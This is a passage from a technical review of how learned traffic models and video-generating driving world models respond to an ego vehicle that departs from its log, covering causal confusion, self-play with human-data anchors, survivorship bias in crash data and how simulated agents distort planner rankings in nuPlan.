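For one model, MultiPath++, the average error rose only from 0.376 to 0.395 metres, because the error fell in 43% of scenes and this offset much of the increase in the others. Ignoring the direction of the change, Roelofs and colleagues found that the error changed by an average of 0.141 metres per scene, or 37.5% of the original average. Across all the models, this percentage ranged from 25% to 38%. The error changed little in most scenes, but in a few it changed by more than a metre, and by as much as eight.

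Causal confusion may not have been the only fault. Deleting every irrelevant road user changed the error by an average of 0.131 metres across models. Deleting only as many irrelevant road users as there were relevant ones changed it by 0.051 metres, while deleting the relevant ones changed it by 0.145 metres. The models therefore gave relevant road users more weight, and part of the 0.131-metre change may have come from the scenes being unfamiliar and nearly empty. Roelofs and colleagues also found that some forecasts didn't follow the road layout after the deletions, which suggests that the models had used other vehicles to infer where the road was.

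Randomly removing stationary road users during training, with a probability of 0.1, reduced the average change for one version of MultiPath++ from 0.226 to 0.183 metres and lowered its ordinary forecast error. Larger training sets also reduced the problem.

The benchmark measures forecasts of the recording vehicle, so it doesn't show how a simulated follower would respond if the ego vehicle departed from the log. A tester could delete one parked car, keep the random draws and the ego vehicle's early braking the same, and check whether the follower brakes differently.

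Someone still has to decide which cues are irrelevant. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) argues that training data alone can't distinguish a true cause from something that always accompanies it. The paper uses physical knowledge to identify objects that shouldn't affect the planner.

### Missing support and compounding errors

A model that uses sensible cues may still fail when a rollout reaches situations the logs don't cover. *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (2026) describes this weakness in imitation models run in closed loop, where small errors lead to larger ones.

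Take the worst case, in which an agent makes its first error with probability ε at each step and then gets every later step wrong as well. Over T steps, the expected number of wrong steps is

Σ [1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ] ≈ εT²/2, when εT is small

where the sum runs from t = 1 to T. With ε = 0.001 and the 80 steps of an eight-second rollout, an agent makes about 3.2 wrong steps on average. If errors didn't lead to further errors, the average would be 0.08. Doubling the length of the rollout nearly quadruples the number of wrong steps. Real agents often recover, so this is an upper limit for the given ε, but it explains how a model with excellent one-step predictions can drive badly after several seconds.

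The imposed ego path can also put the agents in situations the logs don't cover. Zhang and colleagues (ReactSim-Bench) expect the mismatch with the training data to grow as the ego moves further from its recorded path. But distance from one recording is a poor measure of how unusual a situation is. If the ego brakes two seconds early, it may end up 20 metres from its recorded position but in a situation that occurs thousands of times elsewhere in the logs. A small swerve towards an oncoming car may be much rarer.

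The tester should count the training examples that resemble each test case, such as those with a similar gap, similar speeds and similar braking by the car in front, and then compare collision rates in common and rare cases. The cases compared should be equally difficult, because rare situations are often more dangerous. Suppose every test case requires a follower with a one-second reaction time to brake at 3 m/s². If the simulated follower collides in 5% of common cases and 30% of rare ones, a lack of similar training examples is a likely cause. If it collides in 15% of both, the developer should look for another cause.

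As a further check, the developer can remove one common kind of braking from the training data and retrain the model. If the model then handles that kind as poorly as the naturally rare ones, this supports the diagnosis.

### Why more logs don't reveal a hidden common cause

More logs can fill gaps in support, but they can't correct the bias from a hazard that no log records. In the earlier example, 83% of followers braked in the log, but only 63.5% would brake behind a planner. Going from 100 to 10,000 recorded examples of ego braking cuts the standard error of the 83% estimate from about 3.8 percentage points to 0.4, but the estimate remains about 20 points too high.

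*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) explains why repairs for covariate shift have the same limitation. These repairs change which situations count most in training, but not the recorded relationship between what the imitator observes and what the expert does. If a hidden hazard distorts that relationship, the repaired model still learns the distorted relationship.

Causal confusion and hidden common causes can overlap. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats the dashboard light as the result of a road hazard that also makes the expert brake. Hiding the dashboard can push the network to use the hazard itself, but only if the hazard is visible in the camera image.

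A developer can find out how much a known cause matters by hiding it from the model. For example, the developer could remove pedestrians from the input, retrain the model and measure how its response to imposed braking changes. But this method can't reveal a cause that nobody recorded.

Exposing this error requires imposing the braking on real drivers, because even millions of passive recordings would leave it in place. By the sample-size formula in the previous section, about 48 independent trials would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 83% and 63.5%.

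### Closed-loop fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

In a comparison in *SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025), CATK's closed-loop fine-tuning reduced SMART's collision rate from 0.17 to 0.06 and raised its realism score from 0.720 to 0.766. This is good evidence that the method reduces compounding errors when the model moves all the vehicles. However, when the ego vehicle deviated from the log in ReactSim-Bench, CATK had about as many at-fault collisions as SMART.

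Reinforcement learning lets the model try actions and adjusts the model according to a reward. Ahmadi and colleagues use the realism score as the reward. They argue that closed-loop training is necessary to overcome both accumulated errors and causal confusion.

Reinforcement fine-tuning should help when a false cue often leads to visible failures. For example, a copycat follower that never brakes will produce unrealistic rollouts and lose reward. But a follower might obey the traffic light and ignore the ego ahead of it. If the model also controls the ego, and its ego rarely brakes at green, the follower will rarely lose reward for this mistake. Higher realism scores, such as the leaderboard result of *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, therefore don't show that agents respond better to an ego outside the model's control.

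A safety reward would target collisions more directly. Ahmadi and colleagues cite earlier work in which such a reward reduced a planner's collisions by more than 38% in rare scenarios. But for simulated people, it would also remove collisions that real drivers would have had. Training for a correct response requires an ego vehicle that the model doesn't control, as in the control dropout of Schofield and colleagues. Ideally, that vehicle would also leave its recorded path.

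### Self-play with and without human data

In self-play, agents learn by driving among copies of themselves. Early in training they move almost at random, so each agent meets many situations that no human log contains. Each agent also experiences the consequences of its own actions, so self-play is a natural way to correct errors caused by situations missing from the logs.

Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, rewarded agents for reaching a destination and penalised them for collisions and leaving the road. The agents received no history, so they had no past actions to copy. In 10,000 unseen scenes, 99.81% of agents reached their goal and 0.44% collided. The researchers put the collision rate of leading imitation models at about 4%. They aimed to build reliable agents, and these results don't show that the agents drive like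 people.

*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* tests whether a small amount of human driving can correct this. The researchers first train an imitation model, called the anchor, on as little as 30 minutes of recordings. They then run self-play with the loss

L = L_RL + λ × average of KL(anchor ‖ policy)

The first term rewards safe arrival. The second is a penalty that grows as the policy's action probabilities move away from the anchor's, and it is averaged over the situations the policy reaches. The weight λ is 0.075.

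The table compares agents with the anchor, agents without it, and a fine-tuned version of SMART. In the replay test, the model controls one car while all other road users repeat their recorded motion.

| Model | Human driving data | Collisions among copies | At-fault collisions among replayed road users | Off road among replayed road users | Realism score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play without an anchor | None | 1.0% | 2.1% | 0.6% | 0.680 |
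| Self-play with an anchor | 30 minutes | 0.2% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 0.725 |
| Fine-tuned SMART | 52 days | 6.1% | 1.6% | 1.1% | 0.755 |

The anchor reduced at-fault collisions by two thirds, but the agents left the road more often. With a three-hour anchor, the share of collisions that were severe, with a speed change above 15 mph (24 km/h), also fell from 23.3% to 2.0%.

Other measures suggest that the anchored agents were also more like people. Agents without an anchor hurried to their destinations in an average of 3.8 seconds, compared with 6.4 seconds for anchored agents. Anchoring also reduced the agents' average distance ahead of or behind the recorded person from 13.3 to 5.6 metres. But adding more human data to the anchor didn't raise the agents' realism score further.

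Chang and colleagues use a large imitation model as the anchor. Their agents scored 0.741 for realism, compared with 0.710 for self-play alone and 0.766 for the imitation model. Chang and colleagues also tested 38 planners among different kinds of simulated traffic. The planners' scores under log replay correlated less with their scores among the new agents than with their scores among the imitation model's agents. Chang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that their agents react more, but it is weak evidence that they react correctly, because erratic agents would also lower the correlation.

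### Whether self-play agents respond as people do

The main objection to self-play is that agents can learn to drive competently without learning to drive as people do. Driving has many workable conventions, and agents that meet only copies of themselves may settle on one that people don't use. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* raises this objection and reports that agents without an anchor drive aggressively and thread through narrow gaps. If the ego brakes early, such an agent might avoid a collision by swerving around it, where most people would brake.

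The reply is that the anchor pulls agents towards human conventions, while self-play teaches them to cope with situations outside the logs. Agents arrive faster without an anchor and move at a more human pace with one, which supports this reply. *SHRED* (2026) goes further, reporting that self-play with several types of road user can produce realistic mixed traffic without any demonstrations.

But the anchor may not preserve human mistakes. Suppose 2% of drivers react late to a certain manoeuvre and always collide. In a simplified version of the training loss above, with a single decision and a penalty of 1 for a collision, the best policy reacts late with probability q, where q minimises

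q + 0.075 × [−0.98 ln(1 − q) − 0.02 ln q]

The minimum is at q = 0.0014, so the simulated drivers react late in about 0.14% of cases, one fourteenth of the human rate. The traffic therefore has fewer collisions, but it represents human driving less accurately.

The direction of the penalty also matters. Chang and colleagues measure KL(policy ‖ anchor), the reverse of the first version. In this example, a policy with no late reactions would incur a penalty of only 0.02 before weighting, compared with an infinite penalty under the first version. The reversed version discourages actions that people never take but does little to preserve rare ones.

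An anchor learns from passive logs, so it can also bring back the effects of a hidden common cause. If it brakes too readily when the ego brakes, the penalty pulls the self-play agents towards the same error.

The available tests can't show how large these problems are, because they use replayed and rule-based road users. The paper on the 30-minute anchor acknowledges that both are stand-ins for people. A stronger test would put the learned agents in the oncoming-car and merging experiments described earlier and compare their choices and reaction times with those of the human participants.

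### Driver models with built-in structure

Another approach is to specify part of the driver's decision process in advance, as Schumann and colleagues did with their simulated driver. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) builds in the same kind of perception and gradual accumulation of evidence. The model's response depends on what the driver could have perceived, so it has no access to the planner's intentions and should not use a distant parked car as a cue.

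This approach has the most direct evidence of human-like responses, since Schumann and colleagues' driver model crashed nearly as often as people did in the hardest oncoming-car variant. A developer who judged repairs only by the number of collisions would reject such a model. The approach's weakness is that the tests covered only a few conflicts with one other vehicle.

A developer could use a structured model for sudden conflicts and a learned model for ordinary traffic. The switch between them would need separate tests, because a following vehicle that changes models while braking might behave unlike either model.

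A causal graph, which shows which variables influence which others, is another kind of built-in structure. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* assumes the graph is known and uses it to adjust for common causes. Its exact guarantees depend on the graph being correct, and the developer still needs data on the variables used in the adjustment.

### Collecting interventional data

Experiments on real drivers address hidden common causes directly, and they can also settle which of several cues people use. Because each trial is expensive, the developer should choose manoeuvres on which candidate models disagree. De Haan and colleagues measure disagreement in a situation X as

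D(X) = average over models of KL(model's action probabilities ‖ average probabilities)

In the earlier example, one follower is guided by the traffic light and the other by the car ahead. When the light is red and the car ahead brakes, both followers brake, so D = 0. When the car ahead brakes at green, the follower guided by the light brakes with probability 0.04 and the other with probability 1, so D = 0.61. A trial at green can therefore distinguish between the models, which another thousand recordings of ordinary stops at red would not do.

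The developer should use some of the experimental results for training and keep others for testing. Otherwise, a model could learn the right response to the manoeuvres in the experiment without responding correctly to any others.

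## Testing models that generate camera video

The traffic models discussed so far output positions and speeds, whereas a driving world model outputs camera video. It takes about a second of past footage and a path for the ego vehicle, and generates the video that the vehicle's camera would record along that path. Other road users appear in the generated video, so the model also determines how they behave.

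Many of these models generate video by removing noise. During training, the developer compresses the recorded future video into an array of numbers z and mixes it with random noise ε:

z_τ = (1 − τ)z + τε

The network receives this mixture, the past frames and the ego path, and learns to predict ε − z, the direction from the clean video to the noise. To generate a video, the model starts from pure noise (τ = 1), follows the predicted direction backwards in small steps to τ = 0, and decodes the result into frames.

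This kind of training gives no special weight to other road users. In a 576 × 320 image with a 70-degree field of view, a car 19 metres ahead covers about 0.7% of the pixels. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) reports that when a loss weights the whole image equally, the background dominates it, and that models trained this way reproduce the behaviour of safety-relevant road users poorly.

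### Agents made of pixels

To measure how other vehicles respond in generated video, a tester must detect them, link the detections from frame to frame and estimate how each vehicle moved. The tester must also recover the ego vehicle's path from the video, because the model may not have followed its instructions. For example, if the ego vehicle was supposed to cut across another car but slows down instead, the video can't show how that car would respond to being cut off.

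Models that generate video can also fail in ways that models of positions and speeds normally can't. A car may lose its shape, fade out or appear from nowhere. If a car disappears just before a conflict, a collision detector reports a safe outcome even though no one reacted.

A front camera never shows the car behind the ego, so its video can't show how that car responds in this report's running example. A more suitable test for a front camera has the ego turn left across the path of an oncoming car, which then has to slow down.

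### ReactDrive's model of the other vehicles

*ReactDrive* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a separate module for road users to an existing video model, Cosmos3. The module takes in 13 past frames and the ego's path, and estimates the position and velocity of up to 16 road users in each of the next 48 frames (4.8 seconds). The video generator receives these estimates along with the past frames and the ego's path. One part of the training loss compares the estimates with the road users' recorded motion, and another compares the generated video with the recorded video.

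For a given history and ego path, the module produces only one estimate of how the others will move. Its position loss is the absolute error, and the single prediction that minimises this is the median. If 70% of oncoming drivers slow down for a particular turn and 30% keep going, the median lies among those who slow down. The module would then tend to predict slowing every time, like the hypothetical model in an earlier section that always yields. The video generator still uses random noise, but it starts from that one estimate.

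The module also receives the ego's whole future path at once, so its estimate of the oncoming car's position after one second can depend on what the ego does after four seconds. This future leakage may make the oncoming car slow for a turn that the ego hasn't begun.

Wang and colleagues don't test for this, but the earlier check, with two ego paths that separate after a few seconds, would work here. The module is deterministic, so any difference beyond rounding error in its estimates for the time before the paths separate would be leakage.

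### What the automatic measures can detect

When the ego vehicle follows its recorded path, the generated video can be compared with the recorded one. Wang and colleagues detect vehicles in both videos and measure the distance between each vehicle's two image positions, in units of its height in the image. ReactDrive's average error was 1.03 on Waymo's data and 0.73 on nuPlan's, compared with 1.14 and 0.98 for Cosmos3. Without the new module, ReactDrive's error on Waymo's data rose to 1.14, so the module helps to reproduce recorded motion.

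This is weak evidence about responses, partly because leakage can improve a match with the log, as it did for Trajectron++. The measure is also much more sensitive to sideways movement than to braking. For a camera 1.5 metres above the road and a car 1.5 metres tall, 20 metres straight ahead, the error is about 0.05 if the generated car is 2 metres too far away, but about 1.3 if it is 2 metres too far to one side. The average includes only frames in which the detector finds the car in both videos, so a car adds no error after it vanishes.

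Wang and colleagues tested altered paths by applying five manoeuvres to 100 scenes from each dataset: lane changes to the left and right, acceleration, deceleration and a stop. ReactDrive followed these paths with about a fifth less error than Cosmos3. Its estimated collision rate was 0.26% on Waymo's data, compared with 0.47% for Cosmos3, and 0.09% on nuPlan's, compared with 0.53%.

These rates are the share of frames in which a detector finds another vehicle's box overlapping the area of the image just ahead of the ego. A flagged frame isn't necessarily a crash. The detector could flag a car waiting close in front at a red light, and it might miss one that hits the ego from the side. The rates are also so low that the difference on Waymo's data could come from one or two videos. Over 500 videos, 0.26% equals all the frames of 1.3 videos, and 0.47% equals those of 2.4. Unlike the deviations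 in ReactSim-Bench, these manoeuvres weren't selected to cause a conflict, so many of the scenes may not have required any response.

### What people's preferences can establish

Because no recording shows how road users would have responded to the altered paths, Wang and colleagues asked 34 people to compare pairs of videos. In each pair, one video came from ReactDrive and the other from one of five other models. Both showed the same scene and manoeuvre, and the models' names were hidden. In 598 of 623 comparisons (96.0%), people judged that the other road users responded more appropriately in ReactDrive's video.

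The published figure combines results against all five competitors, some of which distorted vehicles badly. Weak competitors are unlikely to be the only reason for the preference for ReactDrive, however. Cosmos3 probably appeared in about 125 of the comparisons, so even if all 25 of ReactDrive's losses were against Cosmos3, ReactDrive would still have won about 80% of their comparisons.

People's judgements of the responses are harder to separate from visual quality. They also preferred ReactDrive's visual quality in 91.8% of comparisons, and it is easier to accept that a car is reacting sensibly when it keeps its shape. In at least 26 comparisons, people preferred the other model's visual quality but ReactDrive's responses, so the two judgements weren't identical. A better control would be a version of ReactDrive without the road-user module, because it scored almost the same as the full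 version on automatic measures of visual quality. If people still strongly preferred the full version's responses, visual quality would be an unlikely explanation.

*BirdDreams* (2026) reports a similar preference test, in which two models received the same road layout and altered ego path and had to generate the other vehicles' behaviour. Participants preferred BirdDreams to a modified version of an earlier model, OmniDreams. The original OmniDreams replays the other vehicles' recorded motion.

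Such tests can identify responses that look absurd, but not how often real drivers would respond in a given way, because each video shows one outcome and a viewer may find a polite driver more plausible than a careless one. Even if 30% of real drivers wouldn't slow for the turn, viewers could always prefer videos from a model in which every driver does.

### Preserving what happened in a particular episode

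A developer may also want to know what would have happened in one recorded episode if the ego had driven differently. Zhang and colleagues argue in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* that the usual way of using a world model doesn't answer this. Let H be the footage before the ego's action changes, F the recorded footage after it, a′ the new action and w the state of the world, including things the camera hasn't yet shown. The usual prediction is

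p(Y | H, a′) = ∫ p(Y | w, a′) p(w | H) dw

while the counterfactual is

p(Y under a′ | H, F) = ∫ p(Y | w, a′) p(w | H, F) dw

The only difference is that the second formula also uses F to infer the state of the world. If the recording shows a car pulling out of a side street, the counterfactual should usually include that car. The usual prediction may leave it out because the model never received that part of the recording.

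To measure this, Zhang and colleagues built 186 test cases in the CARLA simulator, which, as in BranchDrive, lets researchers rerun a scene with a different ego action. Each case has a recorded run, a rerun with the new ego action (P), and a rerun with that action but without the event, such as the car pulling out (U). The model receives 1.5 seconds of history and predicts one more second. With s(A, B) for the similarity of two videos according to an image-recognition network, the score for a prediction Y is

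recovered fraction = [s(Y, P) − s(Y, U) + d] / 2d, where d = 1 − s(P, U)

The score is 1 if the prediction matches the rerun with the event and 0 if it matches the rerun without it. The usual method scored 0.38 with the model Vista and 0.31 with the model DrivingWorld. The researchers then moved pixels from the recorded continuation into the new camera view and had the same models fill in the gaps, which raised the scores to 0.70 and 0.67.

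The result supports the argument that the models lacked necessary information. Pixels from half a second earlier brought almost no improvement. But pixels from a different episode with a similar event scored 0.62 and 0.64, although those videos looked much less like the correct one. The recovered fraction therefore depends heavily on whether the video shows the right kind of event, and much less on whether it shows this particular episode.

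A low score also doesn't mean that a model mispredicts the effect of an intervention. Suppose a waiting car pulls out on 10% of similar approaches. A correct model would show the car pulling out in 10% of its videos, so it would average only about 0.1 on cases where the car did pull out.

The benchmark also does not test how other vehicles respond, because they follow fixed scripts. After the first second or so, the repair has the same fault as log replay. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian who would have stopped if the ego vehicle had slowed, but who keeps walking because the pixels come from the recording.

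### Logs of encounters that ended safely

*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* gives another reason generated traffic may look too safe. Crashes are rare, researchers can't stage many on public roads, and the drivers of the recording vehicles usually resolve a conflict before it becomes a crash. Dangerous encounters in driving logs therefore almost always end safely.

Suppose 1,000 drivers turn left too close to an oncoming car and 200 of them crash, but the log contains only encounters that ended safely. A model trained on the other 800 would learn that this turn never causes a crash, when the true rate is 20%. More logs collected in the same way would not correct the error, because they would also leave out the crashes. This problem differs from poor support, in which the logs contain too few dangerous situations.

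To test this, the researchers compared Vista and another existing model, GEM, with their own model, trained on both ordinary driving and accident videos. They used 100 real dashcam videos in which the recording car was in a collision. They gave each model a frame from shortly before the impact and the recording car's path, but no information about how the other cars would move. People who didn't know which model had produced a video then judged whether it showed a collision.

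| Model | Collision shown, starting 0.5 s before a real impact | Collision shown, starting from ordinary dashcam driving |
|---|---|---|
| Vista | 9% | 2% |
| GEM | 12% | 2% |
| Model trained with accident videos | 86% | 8% |

Half a second before impact, it is usually too late to prevent a crash, so Vista and GEM are clearly wrong to generate so few. The most common way they avoided the crash was by moving the ego off its given path, for example by braking. In other videos, the two vehicles moved at the same speed so that the gap never closed, or the scene froze. These failures accounted for nearly two thirds of the scenes for each model. In the rest of the crash-free videos, the other road user changed course or speed, or vanished. In one scene, where a van was about to hit the ego from the side, Vista made the van disappear and GEM stopped the ego.

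A low collision rate in generated video, such as ReactDrive's, could therefore be a sign of this bias as well as of good responses.

The 86% may overstate how well the new model predicts crashes from the visible scene. The recorded path continues after the impact, so it can include the sudden stop or deflection that the crash caused. The researchers also smoothed each path, which spreads some of that motion into the moments before the impact. All three models received this information, but only the new one had trained on crashes and could have learned to associate such motion with them. A tester could check for this by replacing the recorded path with one that continues at the car's speed and heading from before the crash.

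Another test suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. The researchers filmed a pedestrian dummy crossing in front of a research van, then gave the models an invented path on which the van kept driving, with no trace of a crash. In the example they show, the van closes in on the dummy in the new model's video but stays at a nearly constant distance from it in Vista's.

The comparison with ordinary driving is also limited because its clips come from well before any danger developed. A model that generated a crash whenever two vehicles came close could therefore do well in both columns of the table. Near misses would be a better control. Crashes also made up about 41% of the new model's training examples, far more than in real driving, which could make it predict crashes too often. Its false collision rate was 8% (four of 50 clips), with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 19%. On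 100 clips from another dataset of ordinary driving, no model had a false collision rate above 1%.

### Adding unsafe driving from a simulator

In *ReSim*, Yang, Chitta and colleagues (2025) added dangerous driving to the training data without using real accidents. They combined about four million clips of real driving with 88,000 clips from the CARLA simulator. Roughly half of the simulated clips are hazardous. In these, a competent driving program controls the ego vehicle for one second. The vehicle then performs a randomly chosen manoeuvre for four seconds, such as a sharp turn, a forced lane change or full throttle behind another car with the brakes disabled.

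The simulated CARLA clips helped the model follow an imposed ego path. On Waymo footage that the model hadn't trained on, the average path error was 1.18 without them and 0.86 with them. Real footage scored 0.58 rather than zero because the program that recovers the path from the video makes errors. In a separate study with dangerous ego paths, 15 people compared videos from three models, and ReSim received the most votes for both realism and following the path.

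These tests mainly concern the ego vehicle, but the data could also affect how other road users respond. The random manoeuvres are interventions, which a passive log lacks. However, as in BranchDrive, the other vehicles' reactions come from CARLA's programs, and a video model could make those reactions look like real traffic. Real accident videos show human reactions, but nobody chose the drivers' actions at random.

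### Requirements before trusting a verdict

In *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) propose that a world model should pass a series of tests before anyone uses it as evidence that a planner is safe. The tests are arranged in levels, and each level requires the ones before it. They adapt the idea from conventional simulator engineering, where developers must show that a simulator is accurate enough for a stated purpose.

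| Level | What the developer must show |
|---|---|
| L0 | The video looks realistic and stays coherent |
| L1 | Different ego actions lead to correspondingly different videos |
| L2 | The model's reactions are valid within stated conditions and for a stated length of time, and it rejects inputs outside them |
| L3 | Testers can tell whether a failure came from the world model or the planner |
| L4 | Results in the world model predict results on real roads |

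Oefinger and colleagues applied the lower levels to Vista and a newer model, Epona, using 400 clips. Vista had slightly better visual quality, with a Fréchet video distance of 151.3 against 159.4 (lower is better), but Epona carried out the commanded manoeuvre in 54% of clips, compared with 33% for Vista. Two models are too few to show how often rankings by visual quality and by response to commands disagree, and the researchers note that the models also differ in size, design and training data. There was a smaller disagreement of the same kind in ReactDrive, where removing the road-user module slightly improved one measure of image quality but increased the errors in other vehicles' motion.

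As applied here, L1 is a weak test of how other road users respond, because Oefinger and colleagues measured only the ego's motion. A model could pass while every other car repeated its recorded path. L2 covers responses, but it requires a comparison with real behaviour, which the researchers didn't make. That comparison would need the same data on human responses as a test of any other traffic model, along with a reliable way to recover each vehicle's motion from the video.

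Vista's average error in following its commanded path stayed within 1.8 metres, half the width of a lane, for 1.6 seconds, and Epona's did so for 3.2 seconds. If a driver needs about a second to react, a tester has roughly 0.6 seconds to observe the response in Vista, and about 2.2 seconds in Epona, before the ego vehicle strays too far from the manoeuvre under test.

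## How wrong responses distort the judgement of a planner

Developers simulate traffic mainly to decide whether a planner is safe enough, or better than the one it would replace. Errors in how the simulated agents respond distort that decision. Agents that don't react cause collisions that aren't the planner's fault. Agents that yield too readily make aggressive driving look safe, and agents that react too early prevent hard situations from arising.

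### False collisions under log replay

*SimNet* tested a planner trained to imitate human driving, first among replayed road users and then among the paper's own learned ones. Rear collisions fell from 60 with the replayed road users to 2 with the learned ones. Some of the 60 were false, because the planner had driven slightly slower than the recorded driver and the replayed car behind had not adjusted. In others the planner was at fault, because it failed to set off at a green light and the replayed car drove into it.

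Cases of passiveness rose by 92, from 32 to 124, while rear collisions fell by only 58, so relabelled collisions can't explain the whole increase. The researchers found that the planner would not set off at a junction while the cars around it stood still. It had learned to start when the car behind moved slightly, a case of causal confusion. In replay, the car behind moves when it did in the log, but a reactive follower waits for the ego vehicle, so neither moves.

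SimNet's own agents had the same fault. In some of the 124 cases, real neighbours might therefore have moved first and prompted the planner to move. The test revealed a real weakness, but it doesn't measure how often the planner would hold up traffic.

*AETHER* (Li, Zhao et al., 2026) makes a similar comparison with four newer planners that drive from simulated sensor data. Its reactive cars follow the log until something blocks them, then brake according to the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). Over 656 pairs of runs, collisions that were not the planner's fault fell from 195 with replayed cars to 9 with reactive ones. Only 6% of the 195 followed hard braking by the ego vehicle. Collisions that were the planner's fault rose from 113 to 139, but this difference could be due to chance.

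The four planners finished in the same order in both kinds of traffic, although the differences between adjacent planners were too small to separate them. Replay can therefore greatly exaggerate how often planners crash and still rank them correctly, provided it affects them about equally. The braking rule is designed to avoid collisions, so the figure of 9 doesn't measure human driving. Li and colleagues say that the match with real driving is untested.

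### One hundred cut-ins

Agents that yield too readily don't affect all planners equally. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a planner cuts in front of another car 100 times. People would make room in 70 cases, leaving 30 conflicts that the planner must resolve itself by braking or turning back. Simulated agents make room in 95 cases, leaving 5. The simulator misses 25 of the 30 conflicts, or 83%, and understates their number by a factor of six. (A model that always yields would miss all 30.)

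If one unresolved conflict in ten ends in a collision, the expected number of collisions is 3 among human drivers and 0.5 in the simulator. The chance of completing the whole test without a collision is then about 61% in the simulator, compared with 5% among human drivers.

Suppose the developer awards 1 point for each completed cut-in, deducts 5 for each unresolved conflict, and gives 0 to a planner that stays in its lane. The planner that cuts in scores 95 − 25 = 70 in the simulator, but it would score 70 − 150 = −80 among people. The simulator therefore ranks it above the planner that stays in its lane, when it would rank below that planner among people.

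Cautious traffic can also lower a planner's score. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) tested planners among eight kinds of traffic in 1,000 busy scenes. PDM, a rule-based planner that can't change lanes, scored 24 among IDM cars but 8 among deliberately cautious agents, which blocked its way. A more assertive planner trained by self-play fell only from 45 to 40, so its lead over PDM widened.

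### Conflicts that never arise

An agent that yields too early may remove a conflict that the planner would still face if the agent yielded late. Suppose a simulated follower starts braking at 2 m/s² one second before a cut-in, while a real driver would start one second after it. By the time the real driver brakes, the simulated car has already lost 4 m/s and dropped back 4 metres. The planner merges into a comfortable gap and never has to abandon the manoeuvre, so the test doesn't show whether it could.

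To check whether the follower reacts too early to a cut-in, the tester could replay the follower's motion from a run without the cut-in until one second after the cut-in begins, then return control to the model. If the planner's near misses rise sharply, its earlier record depended on agents that reacted too soon.

### Replacing nuPlan's rule-based traffic

The standard reactive cars in the nuPlan simulator follow the IDM, so they respond only to the vehicle ahead in their lane. They may ignore a car that is trying to merge, then brake too hard once it is in front of them. In *When Planners Meet Reality*, Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025) replaced these reactive cars with SMART agents trained on 150,000 nuPlan scenes. They ran 13 planners, and a replay of the human's recorded drive, in both kinds of traffic. The score runs from 0 to 100 and rewards progress, comfort and safe distances.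 An at-fault collision or leaving the drivable area reduces a scene's score to zero.

On the standard set of 1,090 scenes, 12 of the 13 planners scored 2 to 8 points lower among SMART agents than in IDM traffic. Planners trained by imitation lost 5.2 points on average, hybrids of rules and learning 3.3, and rule-based planners 2.0. On a harder set of scenes, imitation planners lost the least, averaging 2.8 points, compared with 4.8 for hybrids and 4.5 for rule-based planners. Hagedorn and colleagues conclude that IDM traffic makes planners look better than they are, because its cars leave large gaps and yield early. Some scores rose with SMART agents in lane changes and turns, where it helps that these agents react to cars in the next lane.

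They also conclude that IDM traffic distorts rankings, but the planners' order on the standard scenes barely changed. CaRL, a planner trained by reinforcement learning, went from a three-way tie at 93 to a one-point lead at 90. Apart from ties, only two of the weakest planners swapped places.

The planners' ranking changed more in the test of lane changes in dense traffic. PlanTF and DTPP led with scores of 74 and 73 among IDM cars but fell to 42 and 24 among SMART agents. A simple planner that also follows the IDM rose from fourth place to first, although its score fell from 63 to 53. This test had only ten scenes, so a drop from a perfect score to zero in one scene lowers the average by 10 points.

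Hagedorn and colleagues made the simulation repeatable by always choosing SMART's most probable movement, which can produce wrong behaviour even if the model's probabilities are correct. If each cut-in involved only one decision and the correct probability of yielding were 70%, the simulated agents would yield every time, and the 30% of cut-ins that should leave a conflict unresolved would never appear. If the correct probability were 40%, the agents would never yield.

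### nuPlan-R and the opposite result

*nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaced the same IDM cars with a diffusion model. Only the vehicles that interact most with the ego vehicle react, and the rest replay the log. The table compares the two studies on the hard scenes, for planners that both tested.

| What drives the ego | IDM cars (Hagedorn) | SMART agents (Hagedorn) | IDM cars (Peng) | nuPlan-R agents (Peng) |
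|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human drive | 69 | 64 | 69 | 86 |
| IDM planner (rules) | 62 | 55 | 62 | 57 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 76 | 74 | 75 | 67 |
| PDM-Hybrid (rules and learning) | 76 | 72 | 76 | 67 |
| PlanTF (imitation) | 59 | 58 | 60 | 73 |
| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 68 | 63 | 69 | 76 |
| GC-PGP (imitation) | 43 | 41 | 43 | 46 |

The two studies' IDM scores nearly match, so the new agents probably account for most of the disagreement. Both studies find that rule-based planners do worse among learned agents in hard scenes, but the imitation planners lose points among SMART agents and gain them in nuPlan-R. PDM-Closed beats Diffusion Planner by 11 points in one simulator and trails it by 8 in the other, so a developer's choice between them would depend on the simulator.

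Part of the explanation may be that nuPlan-R's traffic stays close to the log. In Hagedorn and colleagues' results on their standard scenes, replacing IDM traffic with full log replay raises the recorded human drive's score by 14 points, PlanTF's by 8 and Diffusion Planner's by 7, and leaves PDM-Closed's unchanged. On another set of ordinary scenes, replacing IDM traffic with nuPlan-R's raises the first three scores by 18, 6 and 5 points and lowers PDM-Closed's by 1. The similarity suggests that nuPlan-R, like replay, favours planners that drive as the recorded human did. Favouring them is an error only when the ego departs from the log in a way that other vehicles should respond to.

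### More correct or only different

Both teams have evidence that their agents resemble recorded traffic better than IDM cars do. The positions of SMART agents differ from the recorded ones by an average of 0.75 metres, compared with 9.6 metres for IDM cars. In nuPlan-R, the distribution of times to collision is closer to the log's than it is with IDM cars. But a close match with the log doesn't establish that agents respond correctly, and the results from these two sets of agents support opposite choices between the same planners. At most one of those results can correctly identify the planner that would do better among people in these scenes.

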